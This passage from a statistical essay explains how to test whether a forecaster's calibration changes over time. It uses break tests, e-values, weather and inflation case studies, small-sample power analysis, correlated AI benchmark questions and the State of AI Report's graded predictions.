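Like Fisher's test, a permutation test does not compare coverage with the nominal level. It also assumes that every order is equally likely when calibration is constant, which is false if neighbouring forecasts depend on the same events. Changes in the volatility of outcomes can also make the test unreliable, for example when the analyst shuffles raw forecast errors. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility*, which evaluates professional forecasters, uses a wild bootstrap instead. This method keeps each observation at its date and multiplies it by a random number, so calm and volatile periods stay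 in place.

### Changes that do not last

Searching for a single boundary works poorly when calibration worsens and then recovers. Suppose each miss in the running example came ten forecasts later, so coverage was 100% in the first ten forecasts, 60% in the next 20, and 100% in the last ten. The largest statistic falls from 13.1 to 5.9, well below the critical value of 8.68, because any single boundary leaves good forecasts on both sides.

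Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic*, illustrates the same problem with a forecasting method that performs poorly from 2007 to 2012 but well in the years before and after. A test that only compares averages over two long periods can miss the bad years because the good years can offset them. Casini instead divides the record into short blocks and looks for abrupt changes in forecast losses between them. He reports that the gains in power are largest when the instability is brief or comes near the end of the record.

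The fluctuation test can also find temporary changes. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, designed it to compare two forecasting models whose relative performance may vary over time. The test calculates the average difference in loss over a rolling window and checks whether the largest value is too large to be due to chance. It grew out of their idea of "local performance", which *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2007) measured either by how well the models fitted the data or by their forecast losses.

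An analyst can adapt this to the coverage of a single forecaster. For a window of *m* forecasts with 80% intervals, she calculates

*z* = (number of misses − 0.2*m*) / √(0.16*m*)

and finds the window where *z* is furthest from zero. Because she has looked at many windows, she can't use the usual critical value of 1.96. If the window is half the length of the record, the 5% critical value is about 2.8.

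With a window of 20 forecasts, the most extreme value in the running example is (8 − 4)/√3.2, or 2.24. It is the same in the version with the misses in the middle, so the fluctuation test is less sensitive to where the bad period falls. But 2.24 is not significant in either case. The test compares each window with the nominal level and does not use the fact that the other 20 forecasts had no misses.

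Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend applying Andrews's test directly to the loss differences, along with a related test that allows for several breaks. Allowing for two breaks would help with the shifted record. If the analyst compares forecasts 11 to 30 with the rest, the statistic is again 13.1, but she needs a critical value that accounts for the search over pairs of dates.

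Testing a forecasting model for breaks can't replace testing its forecasts. As Rossi (2022) notes in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. If the economy becomes more volatile, a model can forecast badly even though its parameters haven't changed. Two parameters can also change in ways that offset each other, leaving the model's performance the same.

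### Density forecasts and rationality

*Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2013) extends this approach to full distributions. It adapts the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests so that they can detect errors present in only a fraction of the record, and applies them to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

For the two opposite tilts from an earlier section, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is zero in the pooled record but reaches 0.25 within each half. A test that searches for the largest gap over parts of the record, as well as over PIT levels, can find the tilts, but the wider search again requires a higher critical value.

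Analysts can test forecast rationality in the same way. A forecast is rational if nobody could have predicted its error from information available when the forecaster made it. The usual test regresses the errors on a constant and on that information, and checks whether all the coefficients are zero. This test could miss coefficients that are positive in one period and negative in the next, because they might average to zero. The analyst can instead run the regression in rolling windows and test the largest statistic.

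### Betting against a forecaster

All these tests are for a finished record, so an analyst can't repeat one every month and stop at the first significant result. With e-values, she can test for a change after every forecast.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. One can think of it as the amount an analyst ends up with if she starts with 1 and bets that the forecasts are miscalibrated, at odds that would be fair if they were calibrated. If she ends up with much more than 1, either the forecasts are miscalibrated or she was very lucky.

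For PIT values, Arnold and colleagues use bets based on the beta distribution. When a new PIT value *u* arrives, the analyst multiplies her stake by

*E*(*u*) = *u*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *u*)^(*b* − 1) / B(*a*, *b*)

The constant B(*a*, *b*) makes the multiplier average 1 if *u* is uniform. She must choose *a* and *b* before she sees *u*, and her choice determines the kind of error she bets on. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the multiplier is 2*u*, the upward tilt from the earlier example, so she gains when outcomes are high relative to the forecasts. With *a* = *b* = 2, it is 6*u*(1 − *u*), the hump. If *a* and *b* are both below 1, the multiplier is U-shaped.

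Suppose she bets on an upward tilt and the next eight PIT values are as follows.

| PIT value | Multiplier (2*u*) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.52 |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 4.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 3.23 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.13 |
| 0.85 | 1.7 | 10.42 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 12.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 22.50 |

She can reject calibration at significance level α as soon as the running product reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. The product passes 20 after the eighth forecast.

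This rule relies on Ville's inequality, under which the product has a probability of at most α of *ever* reaching 1/α if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, 100 analysts might each start with a stake of 1, bet against a calibrated forecaster, and quit if they reach 20. The bets are fair, so their final stakes total at most 100 on average, and on average no more than five of them can reach 20. This holds however often they look and however long they continue. The analyst can also report 1 divided by the highest product so far, which is a valid p-value at any time.

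In practice, she doesn't know which error to bet on, so Arnold and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from all earlier PIT values by maximum likelihood and update them after each forecast. Their starting point for the estimate can be calculated by hand. If *m* is the mean of the past PIT values and *v* their variance,

*k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1, *a* = *mk*, *b* = (1 − *m*)*k*

A mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.056 give a *k* of about 3, so *a* is about 2 and *b* is about 1, which is the bet in the table. The first ten multipliers are set to 1 because early estimates are unstable.

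If she bets on the right density, the logarithm of her stake grows on average with each forecast by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT from uniformity. For the tilt, this divergence is 0.193, so her stake takes about 16 forecasts after the warm-up to reach 20 and about 24 to reach 100.

She can also bet on hits and misses. If she bets that an 80% interval really has 60% coverage, a hit multiplies her stake by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and a miss multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2. In the running example, the product of these factors is 2.8 after ten forecasts and peaks at 0.75¹² × 2⁸, or 8.1, after 20 forecasts. It then falls with every hit and ends at 0.03. The product never reaches 20, although Andrews's test and the permutation test both gave strong evidence of a change. Those tests used the whole record, including the second period, to choose the boundary, whereas she can base each bet only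 on past results.

The loss of power is not always so large. Arnold and colleagues simulated 360 forecasts 5,000 times for many combinations of bias and wrong spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, and the e-values were better at detecting a wrong spread. But the e-values were competitive only if the analyst could reject at any time during the record. If she could use only the final product of the e-values, she rejected less often than with the ordinary tests.

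### Overlapping horizons

The running product is valid only when each outcome is known before the next bet. If the analyst evaluates monthly forecasts made three months ahead, she must choose her bet on a forecast before the outcomes of the previous two are known. Arnold and colleagues handle a horizon of *h* steps as follows:

1. She deals the forecasts into *h* subsequences. With *h* = 3, these are forecasts 1, 4, 7 and so on, then 2, 5, 8 and so on, then 3, 6, 9 and so on.
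2. In each subsequence, she estimates the bets and calculates a running product separately.
3. She averages the *h* products.

The average is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance, but Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it, because each product is a martingale only with respect to its own subsequence's information, and the analyst sees the information from all of them. To monitor continuously, the analyst averages the highest value that each product has reached so far, divides that average by 2.718 × ln *h*, and rejects when the result reaches 1/α.

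| Horizon | Average needed at the 5% level | Average needed at the 1% level | Forecasts used up by the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 60 | 299 | 30 |
| 6 steps | 97 | 487 | 60 |
| 12 steps | 135 | 675 | 120 |

The last column is based on ten warm-up forecasts in each subsequence. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the analyst would wait ten years before placing the first bet. In a record of 40 forecasts made four steps ahead, the warm-up would use all the data.

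### German weather forecasts

Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations, one to three days ahead. They used data from 2002 to 2008 to correct the output of a weather model and evaluated the corrected forecasts on later data. With so much data, they could estimate the PIT density more flexibly than with a beta distribution. They used the first year of the evaluation to get a reliable initial estimate.

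The bias of the wind forecasts at Schwerin changed direction at the end of 2011. The running product rose above 10 million by the end of that year, then fell and was close to zero when the record ended. An analyst who looked only at the final value or the PIT histogram would have missed the problem. The peak is valid evidence against calibration, with a p-value of about one in 10 million, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the product reaches as well as its final value.

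The paths also showed what kind of problem each station had. At Helgoland, the product for one-day temperature forecasts rose in the first half of most years but not in the second, which revealed the seasonal bias described earlier. At Mannheim, the product for two-day precipitation forecasts rose steadily to about 100,000. The forecast distributions there were too narrow throughout, so there was no change to detect.

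Evidence of miscalibration took longer to accumulate at longer horizons. For the weather model's uncorrected wind forecasts at Schwerin, the e-value passed 100 million after 21 days of testing at a one-day horizon, 100 days at a two-day horizon, and 271 days at a three-day horizon. Splitting the data into two or three subsequences would not by itself cause such a large delay, so the longer-range forecasts were probably also less miscalibrated.

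### Inflation forecasts

Grob and colleagues applied the method to models that forecast annual inflation one, three, six and twelve months ahead. At the one-month horizon, they had 470 monthly forecasts for the United States (from 1986), 305 for Switzerland (from 2000) and 175 for the euro area (from 2010), all ending in April 2025. They treated an e-value of about 100 as a clear rejection and compared the results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full record.

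The table shows one-month forecasts that the full-sample test did not reject. The ARIMA model uses only past inflation. The dynamic factor model summarises about 20 economic series with a few common factors. The Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) figures are for the version that performed worst.

| Region and model | Full-sample p-value | Highest e-value | When evidence accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
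| United States, ARIMA | 0.26 | 18,200 | 1990s |
| United States, BVAR | 0.31 | 5.7 × 10³⁰ | 2008–2009 |
| Euro area, dynamic factor model | 0.82 | 1.9 × 10⁷ | From late 2022 |
| Euro area, BVAR | 0.16 | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 2021–2022 |
| Switzerland, BVAR | 0.97 | 20,000 | 2008–2009 |

The e-values are so large partly because overconfident forecasts produce PIT values extremely close to 0 or 1. If the analyst bets on a U shape with *a* = *b* = 0.5, a single PIT value of 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies her stake by about 32,000, so a few shocks far outside the forecast distribution can dominate the result.

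Grob and colleagues tested nine models at four horizons in three regions, or 108 sets of forecasts. Even if all of them had been calibrated, a 1% test could have produced about one false alarm. Maximum e-values only slightly above 100, such as 200 for the euro-area ARIMA forecasts, are therefore weak evidence. The maximum e-values in the table are convincing even after a Bonferroni correction, which would raise the threshold from 100 to 10,800.

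The full-sample test missed these failures for different reasons. The euro-area dynamic factor model was well calibrated until 2022, and the year or two of overconfidence that followed had little effect on the full-sample result. The US version's distributions were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, and these errors partly cancelled. But the PIT histogram for the US BVAR forecasts shows clear overconfidence over the full record. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test probably missed it because the test is insensitive to errors in width, and a full-sample Berkowitz test might have detected it.

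Simple models did better overall. In Switzerland, the ARIMA forecasts and a forecast of no change in inflation showed no evidence of miscalibration at any horizon, but in the United States both had e-values above 100 at the one-month horizon. Both tests rejected a US forecast based on the average of the last 20 months. Its e-value rose during calm periods and dropped sharply in the crises of 2008–2009 and 2021–2023.

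In some cases, only the full-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a problem. For US no-change forecasts twelve months ahead, its p-value was 0.003, but the highest e-value was 40. It isn't clear which result to trust. The e-value test had fewer than 40 forecasts in each of its 12 subsequences, and the p-value may be too small because the forecasts overlap.

### When the bets go wrong

An e-value can fall even when the forecasts haven't improved. The US dynamic factor model's e-value fell in the early 2000s because the analyst was still betting that the forecast distributions were too wide. In Switzerland, the e-value for a random forest, a machine-learning model, fell in 2017 and 2018 because the forecasts had become biased while the analyst was still betting mainly that they were too wide. Grob and colleagues therefore plot the PIT density for each period alongside the e-values.

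With the two opposite tilts, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.193 per forecast while the bet on the upward tilt is right. It falls by 0.807 per forecast after the bias reverses, so about five forecasts cancel the gains from 20. The estimates adapt slowly because they use all the past data. After 20 forecasts with one tilt, the pooled PIT values look flat only after another 20 with the opposite tilt, and until then the analyst keeps betting in the wrong direction. In a record of 40, she would never bet on the second tilt. With a warm-up of ten, her stake would typically reach only about 7 before the reversal, which is too little to reject calibration.

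She can limit the damage by holding back part of her stake, since an average of valid e-values is also valid. In the running example, suppose she reserves half of it at the outset for a second bet, starting at forecast 21, that coverage is 95%. Each hit multiplies this half by 0.95/0.8, and after 20 hits she has 15.6 in total instead of 0.03. This is still below 20, and she had to be lucky in choosing the starting date. If she spread the reserve over many possible dates, each bet would start with less.

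The euro-area results include a more extreme failure. One of the simplest forecasting methods assigns equal probability to each of the last 20 monthly inflation figures. If it were calibrated, about 10% of outcomes would fall outside the range of those figures, but 46% did at the one-month horizon. Even so, the e-value never rose above its starting value of 1. A plausible explanation is that inflation moved in long trends, so outcomes fell below the range for a while and then above it, and the bet was repeatedly on the wrong end. At the three-month horizon, the e-value for the same method reached 150 million.

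The euro-area record is also very short at the longest horizon, twelve months. Each subsequence has about 14 forecasts, so only about four remain after a warm-up of ten. The random forest's e-value never exceeded 1.3 at this horizon, which is little evidence for or against its calibration. The BVAR forecasts still reached e-values above 10⁵², even though the test ignores PIT values of exactly 0 or 1, which made up more than 9% of the total.

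## What small samples can and cannot show

The running example has 20 forecasts in each period, and records of AI forecasts are often shorter. Suppose each period contains fewer forecasts, but the forecaster's coverage is still 60% in the first period and 100% in the second.

| Forecasts per period | Hits, first and second period | Fisher's test (two-sided) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 and 20 | 0.003 | 95% |
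| 15 | 9 and 15 | 0.017 | 78% |
| 10 | 6 and 10 | 0.09 | 37% |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | 0.44 | 9% |

The gap is 40 points in every row, but it stops being significant between 15 and 10 forecasts per period. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference, assumed here to be a change in true coverage from 60% to 100%. With five forecasts per period, Fisher's test would miss a change this large 91% of the time.

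### Confidence intervals for coverage

A confidence interval gives the range of true coverage rates that are compatible with the observed hits. The exact 95% interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, has two limits. At the lower limit, the observed number of hits or more would have a probability of 2.5%. At the upper limit, the observed number or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. If all *n* outcomes are hits, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit *L* solves *L*^*n* = 0.025, so 20 hits in 20 give a lower limit of 83%. For *h* hits with at least one miss, *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the limits as quantiles of beta distributions:

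Lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(*h*, *n* − *h* + 1)

Upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(*h* + 1, *n* − *h*)

| Forecasts | 60% observed | 80% observed | 100% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15–95% | 28–99% | 48–100% |
| 10 | 26–88% | 44–97% | 69–100% |
| 20 | 36–81% | 56–94% | 83–100% |
| 50 | 45–74% | 66–90% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 50–70% | 71–87% | 96–100% |

Five forecasts provide very little information about coverage. Even if exactly 80 of 100 outcomes fall within their 80% forecast intervals, the true coverage could plausibly be 72% or 87%.

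"Exact" 95% confidence intervals use the binomial distribution without approximation. They contain the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more, so they tend to be wider than necessary. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, contrasts them with shorter approximate intervals, which contain the true value 95% of the time on average but less often for some true values.

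The usual textbook interval, *c* ± 1.96√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*), is a poor choice in small samples. For 20 hits in 20, its width is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated language-model benchmark results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves well in small samples. For 12 hits in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78% and excludes the nominal level of 80%, while the exact interval just includes it. The evidence of under-coverage in the first period is therefore borderline.

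### Over-coverage takes longer to detect

A few misses can show that 80% intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, but many hits are needed to show that they are too wide. If all *n* outcomes are hits, the one-sided p-value against the nominal level is 0.8^*n*. This is 0.055 for 13 forecasts and 0.044 for 14, so fewer than 14 forecasts cannot show over-coverage at the 5% level.

| Nominal level | Fewest forecasts that can show over-coverage | Fewest that can show under-coverage |
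|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 14 | 2 |
| 90% | 29 | 2 |
| 95% | 59 | 2 |

These are one-sided tests. If the analyst doubles the p-values to allow for errors in either direction, the minimum number of forecasts needed to detect over-coverage rises to 17 for 80% intervals and 36 for 90% intervals.

The minimum sample of 14 forecasts also doesn't make detection likely. If the true coverage of 80% intervals is 95%, the chance that all 14 outcomes fall inside their intervals is only 49%. With 30 forecasts, a result with up to two misses is still significant, and the chance of detecting the over-coverage rises to 81%.

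This asymmetry can distort a comparison of periods. Suppose a forecaster issues ten 80% intervals a year and an analyst tests each year separately. Some years may show significant under-coverage, but no year can show significant over-coverage, however wide the intervals are. An analyst who listed only the significant years would conclude that the forecaster was sometimes overconfident and never too cautious.

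### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Before comparing two periods, the analyst can calculate how many forecasts she needs. Let the true coverage be *c*₁ and *c*₂, with *n* forecasts in each period. The standard error of the difference in observed coverage is

SE = √([*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / *n*)

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. By chance, the observed difference falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true one 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

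*n* = 2.80² × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

An analyst needs about 80 forecasts per period (7.85 × 0.40/0.04) to distinguish 60% coverage from 80%. Fisher's test is more conservative than this formula assumes and needs about 90. Smaller differences require far more data, and by the same formula, distinguishing 70% from 80% takes about 290 forecasts per period.

With only 20 forecasts per period, Fisher's test has a 19% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 80%. A significant result would also exaggerate the change, because significance requires an observed gap of at least 25 points, and in most cases 35 or more, while the true gap is 20.

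Testing one period against the nominal level takes less data than comparing two periods, because the nominal level is known exactly. About 36 forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting that nominal 80% intervals cover only 60% of outcomes. A short record may therefore be enough to show that forecasts were miscalibrated in one period, but not that they were better calibrated in another.

### What full distributions add

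Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses discards most of the information in a forecast distribution. An outcome at the centre of an interval and one just inside its edge both count as hits. Their PIT values differ, so tests that use PIT values can detect the same problem with fewer forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster issues normal distributions with the correct spread, centred correctly in the first period but half a standard deviation too low in the second. Her 80% intervals cover 80% of outcomes in the first period and 74.5% in the second. An analyst who only counts how many outcomes fall inside the intervals would need about 920 forecasts per period to detect the difference. If the analyst instead converts the PIT values to a normal scale, as in Berkowitz's test, their mean differs by 0.5 between the periods and their standard deviation is 1 in both. Detecting that difference takes 7.85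 × 2/0.5², or about 63 forecasts per period.

The gain from comparing PIT values instead of hits is smaller for errors in width. Nominal 80% intervals cover 60% of outcomes if the true standard deviation is 1.52 times the forecast one. To detect this change, an analyst needs about 45 forecasts per period when comparing the spread of the converted PIT values, and about 80 when comparing hits.

Tests based on PIT values can also work with fewer than 14 forecasts. If ten independent forecasts are centred correctly but twice as wide as they should be, the sum of the squared converted values will usually be very small. A one-sided test on this sum would detect the problem 89% of the time, while a test that counts hits would not reach significance even if all ten forecasts were hits.

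These figures assume that the distributions are normal and that the forecaster supplied them in full. If the forecaster gave only a median and an 80% interval, the analyst has to fit a curve to them, and the choice of curve will affect the PIT values. The analyst can still record whether each miss was above or below its interval. If a calibrated forecaster has eight independent misses, the chance that all eight are on the same side is under 1%.

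### Questions with a common cause

All these calculations assume independent forecasts. If one event decides several outcomes, the forecasts contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies to repeated answers from a language model.

Suppose a year contains *m* questions, each with a probability *c* of a hit, and the hits on any two questions have a correlation of *r*. Each question contributes *c*(1 − *c*) to the variance of the number of hits. Each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of questions adds a further *rc*(1 − *c*). The total is

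Variance = *mc*(1 − *c*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which shows how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing *m* by it gives the effective sample size:

Effective sample size = *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

For ten AI questions in one year with a pairwise correlation of *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is 10/5.5, or about two independent questions. Adding more questions from that year hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

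| Correlation *r* | Ten questions are worth | 100 questions are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation varies between pairs, Bay and Yearick show that the same formula holds with the average correlation.

A correlation of 0.5 is high in many other fields. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, measured how similar patients of the same medical practice were on 112 variables. The median correlation was 0.0185. The highest, 0.288, was for whether patients had received a kidney-function test on time, which probably depends heavily on how the practice works. Even this correlation has a large effect when groups are big. With an average of about 120 patients per practice, the 8,808 patients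 provide only about as much information on this variable as 250 independent ones.

Correlation can make a calibrated forecaster look as if her calibration keeps changing. Suppose she issues ten 80% intervals a year, her long-run coverage is 80%, and the correlation *r* between outcomes in the same year is 0.5. If the probability of a hit varies from year to year according to a beta distribution, all ten intervals contain the outcome in 54% of years, compared with 11% if the outcomes were independent. Five or fewer do in 19% of years, compared with 3% under independence.

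The same correlation would undermine the strong result in the running example. Suppose the 40 forecasts came from four years with ten questions each, and the numbers of hits were 6, 6, 10 and 10. A test that treats the forecasts as independent gives a difference of 3.16 standard errors between the two periods, with a p-value of 0.002. Dividing that difference by the square root of the design effect reduces it to 1.35 standard errors and raises the p-value to 0.18.

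The analyst could instead use a permutation test that shuffles whole years, which doesn't require an estimate of *r*. But there are only six ways to choose which two of the four years form the first period, and two of them give a gap this large in one direction or the other. The p-value is therefore 1/3, the lowest possible with four years in total. With four years in each period, it could be as low as 0.03.

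The required sample size also grows. If each year's forecasts provide no more information than two independent forecasts, distinguishing 60% coverage from 80% takes at least 40 years of data in each period, no matter how many questions the forecaster answers each year.

### How closely AI questions are linked

Suppose a forecaster gives intervals in January for the best scores on ten AI benchmarks at the end of the year. In October, a company releases a model that is much better than expected and sets a record on all ten. Every outcome lands above its interval, but the forecaster made only one mistake, underestimating that model. A general trend, such as faster growth in computing power, could have the same effect without any single release.

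Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. A single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 79.4% of their variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the equivalent figure was only about half in the data behind Epoch AI's capability index.

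However, these correlations are between the scores of different models, whereas the design effect depends on correlations between forecasting errors. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates seem more closely related, because newer models do better on almost everything. Forecasters can anticipate some of this progress, and only the part they fail to anticipate causes errors.

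Hits are also less correlated than errors. If errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, hits for 80% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.16, because a hit or miss ignores the direction of the error. Ten such questions provide about as much information as four independent ones. An *r* of 0.5 would require a correlation between errors of slightly more than 0.8 or, for yes/no questions with probabilities near 50%, a correlation of 0.71 between the underlying quantities. An *r* of 0.5 is therefore plausible for a set of similar benchmark questions but probably too high for a varied set of AI questions.

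A variety of questions helps only if their outcomes have different causes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making questions as uncorrelated as possible, both to increase statistical power and to limit how much forecasters benefit from luck. The statistical tests in *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares language models as forecasters, treat all questions as independent. The paper acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in its results, but argues that the harm should be small because the questions come from diverse fields and sources. That argument is weaker for a record that contains only AI questions, because even different kinds of AI benchmarks can be correlated. Zhu found that benchmarks of paid professional work correlated with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

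When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also score well by gambling on that event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who answers many questions about politics and economics in 2025. If she treats one result of the coming US presidential election as certain, she will do very well or very badly on most of them. They recommend testing forecasters over several periods, with different forecast dates as well as different outcome dates, so that the same election affects only one period.

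### Partial pooling

When each period has few forecasts, separate coverage estimates are noisy, but a single estimate for the whole record cannot show changes between periods. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each period's estimate towards the overall one, and pulls it further when the period has fewer forecasts.

The usual model for hits and misses is the beta-binomial. It assumes that the true coverage of each period comes from a beta distribution with mean μ, and that the hits within a period then follow a binomial distribution. A second number, κ, sets how similar the periods are. If κ is large, coverage hardly varies between periods. For a period with *h* hits in *n* forecasts, the estimate is

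Estimated coverage = (*h* + κμ) / (*n* + κ)

This is the coverage the period would have if the analyst added κ imaginary forecasts, a share μ of which were hits. In the running example, μ is 0.8, so with κ = 10 she adds eight hits and two misses to each period. The first period's estimate is then (12 + 8)/(20 + 10), or 67%. The last column of the table shows how much more probable the observed hits are under each value of κ than if coverage had been 80% throughout.

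| κ | First period | Second period | Probability of the data, relative to constant coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 98% | 40 times |
| 10 | 67% | 93% | 16 times |
| 20 | 70% | 90% | 8 times |
| 100 | 77% | 83% | 2 times |

Partial pooling does not remove the uncertainty. With κ = 10, the 95% range for the first period is still roughly 49% to 82%. In shorter periods, the estimates move further towards the overall coverage. Three hits out of five gives an estimate of 73% instead of 60%, and five out of five gives 87% instead of 100%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 13.

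The results depend on κ, and two periods provide little information about it. The best fit is between 1 and 2, but by the usual likelihood criterion, any value up to about 25 is acceptable. An analyst who believes forecasters rarely change could defend an estimate of 70% for the first period, and one who expects large changes could defend 61%. Each should state her choice of κ and show how the estimates vary with it.

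The analyst can give κ a prior distribution instead of fixing it. Bowyer and colleagues do this for benchmarks whose questions fall into groups, such as several questions about the same text. In their simulations, this was the only method that gave reliable intervals at every sample size. However, they generated the data from the same prior that the method used, which favours that method. Their prior puts 95% of its probability on κ below 3. That may be reasonable for texts of very different difficulty, but for a forecasting record it would assume large differences between periods.

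The model also can't show why periods differ. As Bay and Yearick note, a beta distribution implies a correlation between hits in the same group. Here that correlation is *r* = 1/(κ + 1), so a κ of 1 gives the *r* of 0.5 in the earlier example. The forecaster's skill may have changed, or a single surprise may have affected many questions at once, and the hits would look the same in both cases. To tell these causes apart, the analyst needs several separate events within each period.

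### The State of AI Report's predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. By July 2026, it had graded 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions, and it has since graded ten from 2025. The table adds exact 95% confidence intervals for the hit rate, which counts only full hits.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | 95% interval |
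|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 9–76% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 22–96% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 24–91% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 16–84% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 21–86% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 3–56% |

The first seven editions had 31 hits in 59 predictions, or 53%. A chi-squared test of whether the years differ compares each year's hits with the number expected at this overall rate. It gives a statistic of 1.6 with six degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.95. The yearly rates vary slightly less than chance would usually produce, so there is no sign that a common event produced unusually good or bad years.

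A mix of hits and misses doesn't show that the predictions were independent, because a common cause can make some predictions come true and others fail. One of the 2022 predictions listed in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* was that a technology giant would invest over $1 billion in an AI company, which came true when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Another was that over $100 million would go to organisations working on AI alignment, which came true through Anthropic's fundraising. A third, that a prominent chip start-up would close or sell at a steep discount, failed. The investment boom of 2023 plausibly contributed to all three results.

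The 2025 predictions seem much worse, with two hits in ten. Fisher's test against the earlier editions gives a p-value of 0.09, and an analyst who picked out this year because it looked bad should demand stronger evidence than usual. The decline also depends on how the five partials are counted. If they counted as hits, the 2025 rate would be 70%, compared with 66% for the earlier editions. The authors graded one of the five, about the effect of opposition to data centres on the 2026 US elections, before those elections had taken place.

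The authors grade their own predictions, and some verdicts are debatable. In 2021 they predicted that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with ten times fewer parameters. They graded this a hit based on a model that was slightly less accurate and only about five times smaller. In the following year's report, they also broadened the wording of a 2023 prediction about chip companies, by their own account, and then graded it a hit. In a year with eight predictions, changing one verdict moves the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

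The p-value of 0.95 is not evidence that the forecasters' accuracy was stable. Suppose the analyst splits the record at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The editions up to 2022 had 21 hits in 39 predictions, and those of 2023 and 2024 had 10 in 20. The hit rate fell by 4 percentage points, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 23. If the true rate had fallen by 20 points, the test would have had at best about a one-in-three chance of detecting the fall.

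A stable hit rate does not imply stable calibration. The authors say that most of their predictions are about events with low base rates, but they give no probabilities to compare with the hit rate. Their confidence could have changed from year to year while the hit rate stayed the same.

To show that a rate was stable, an analyst has to rule out changes large enough to matter. A standard approach is to choose a margin, such as 10 percentage points, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. If coverage is 80% in both periods, she needs about 270 independent forecasts in each for an 80% chance that the interval falls within the margin. If the hit rate is near 50% in both, she needs about 430. At ten predictions a year, the State of AI Report would need 43 years to make that many for each period.

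## Two expert surveys of AI milestones, 2016 and 2022

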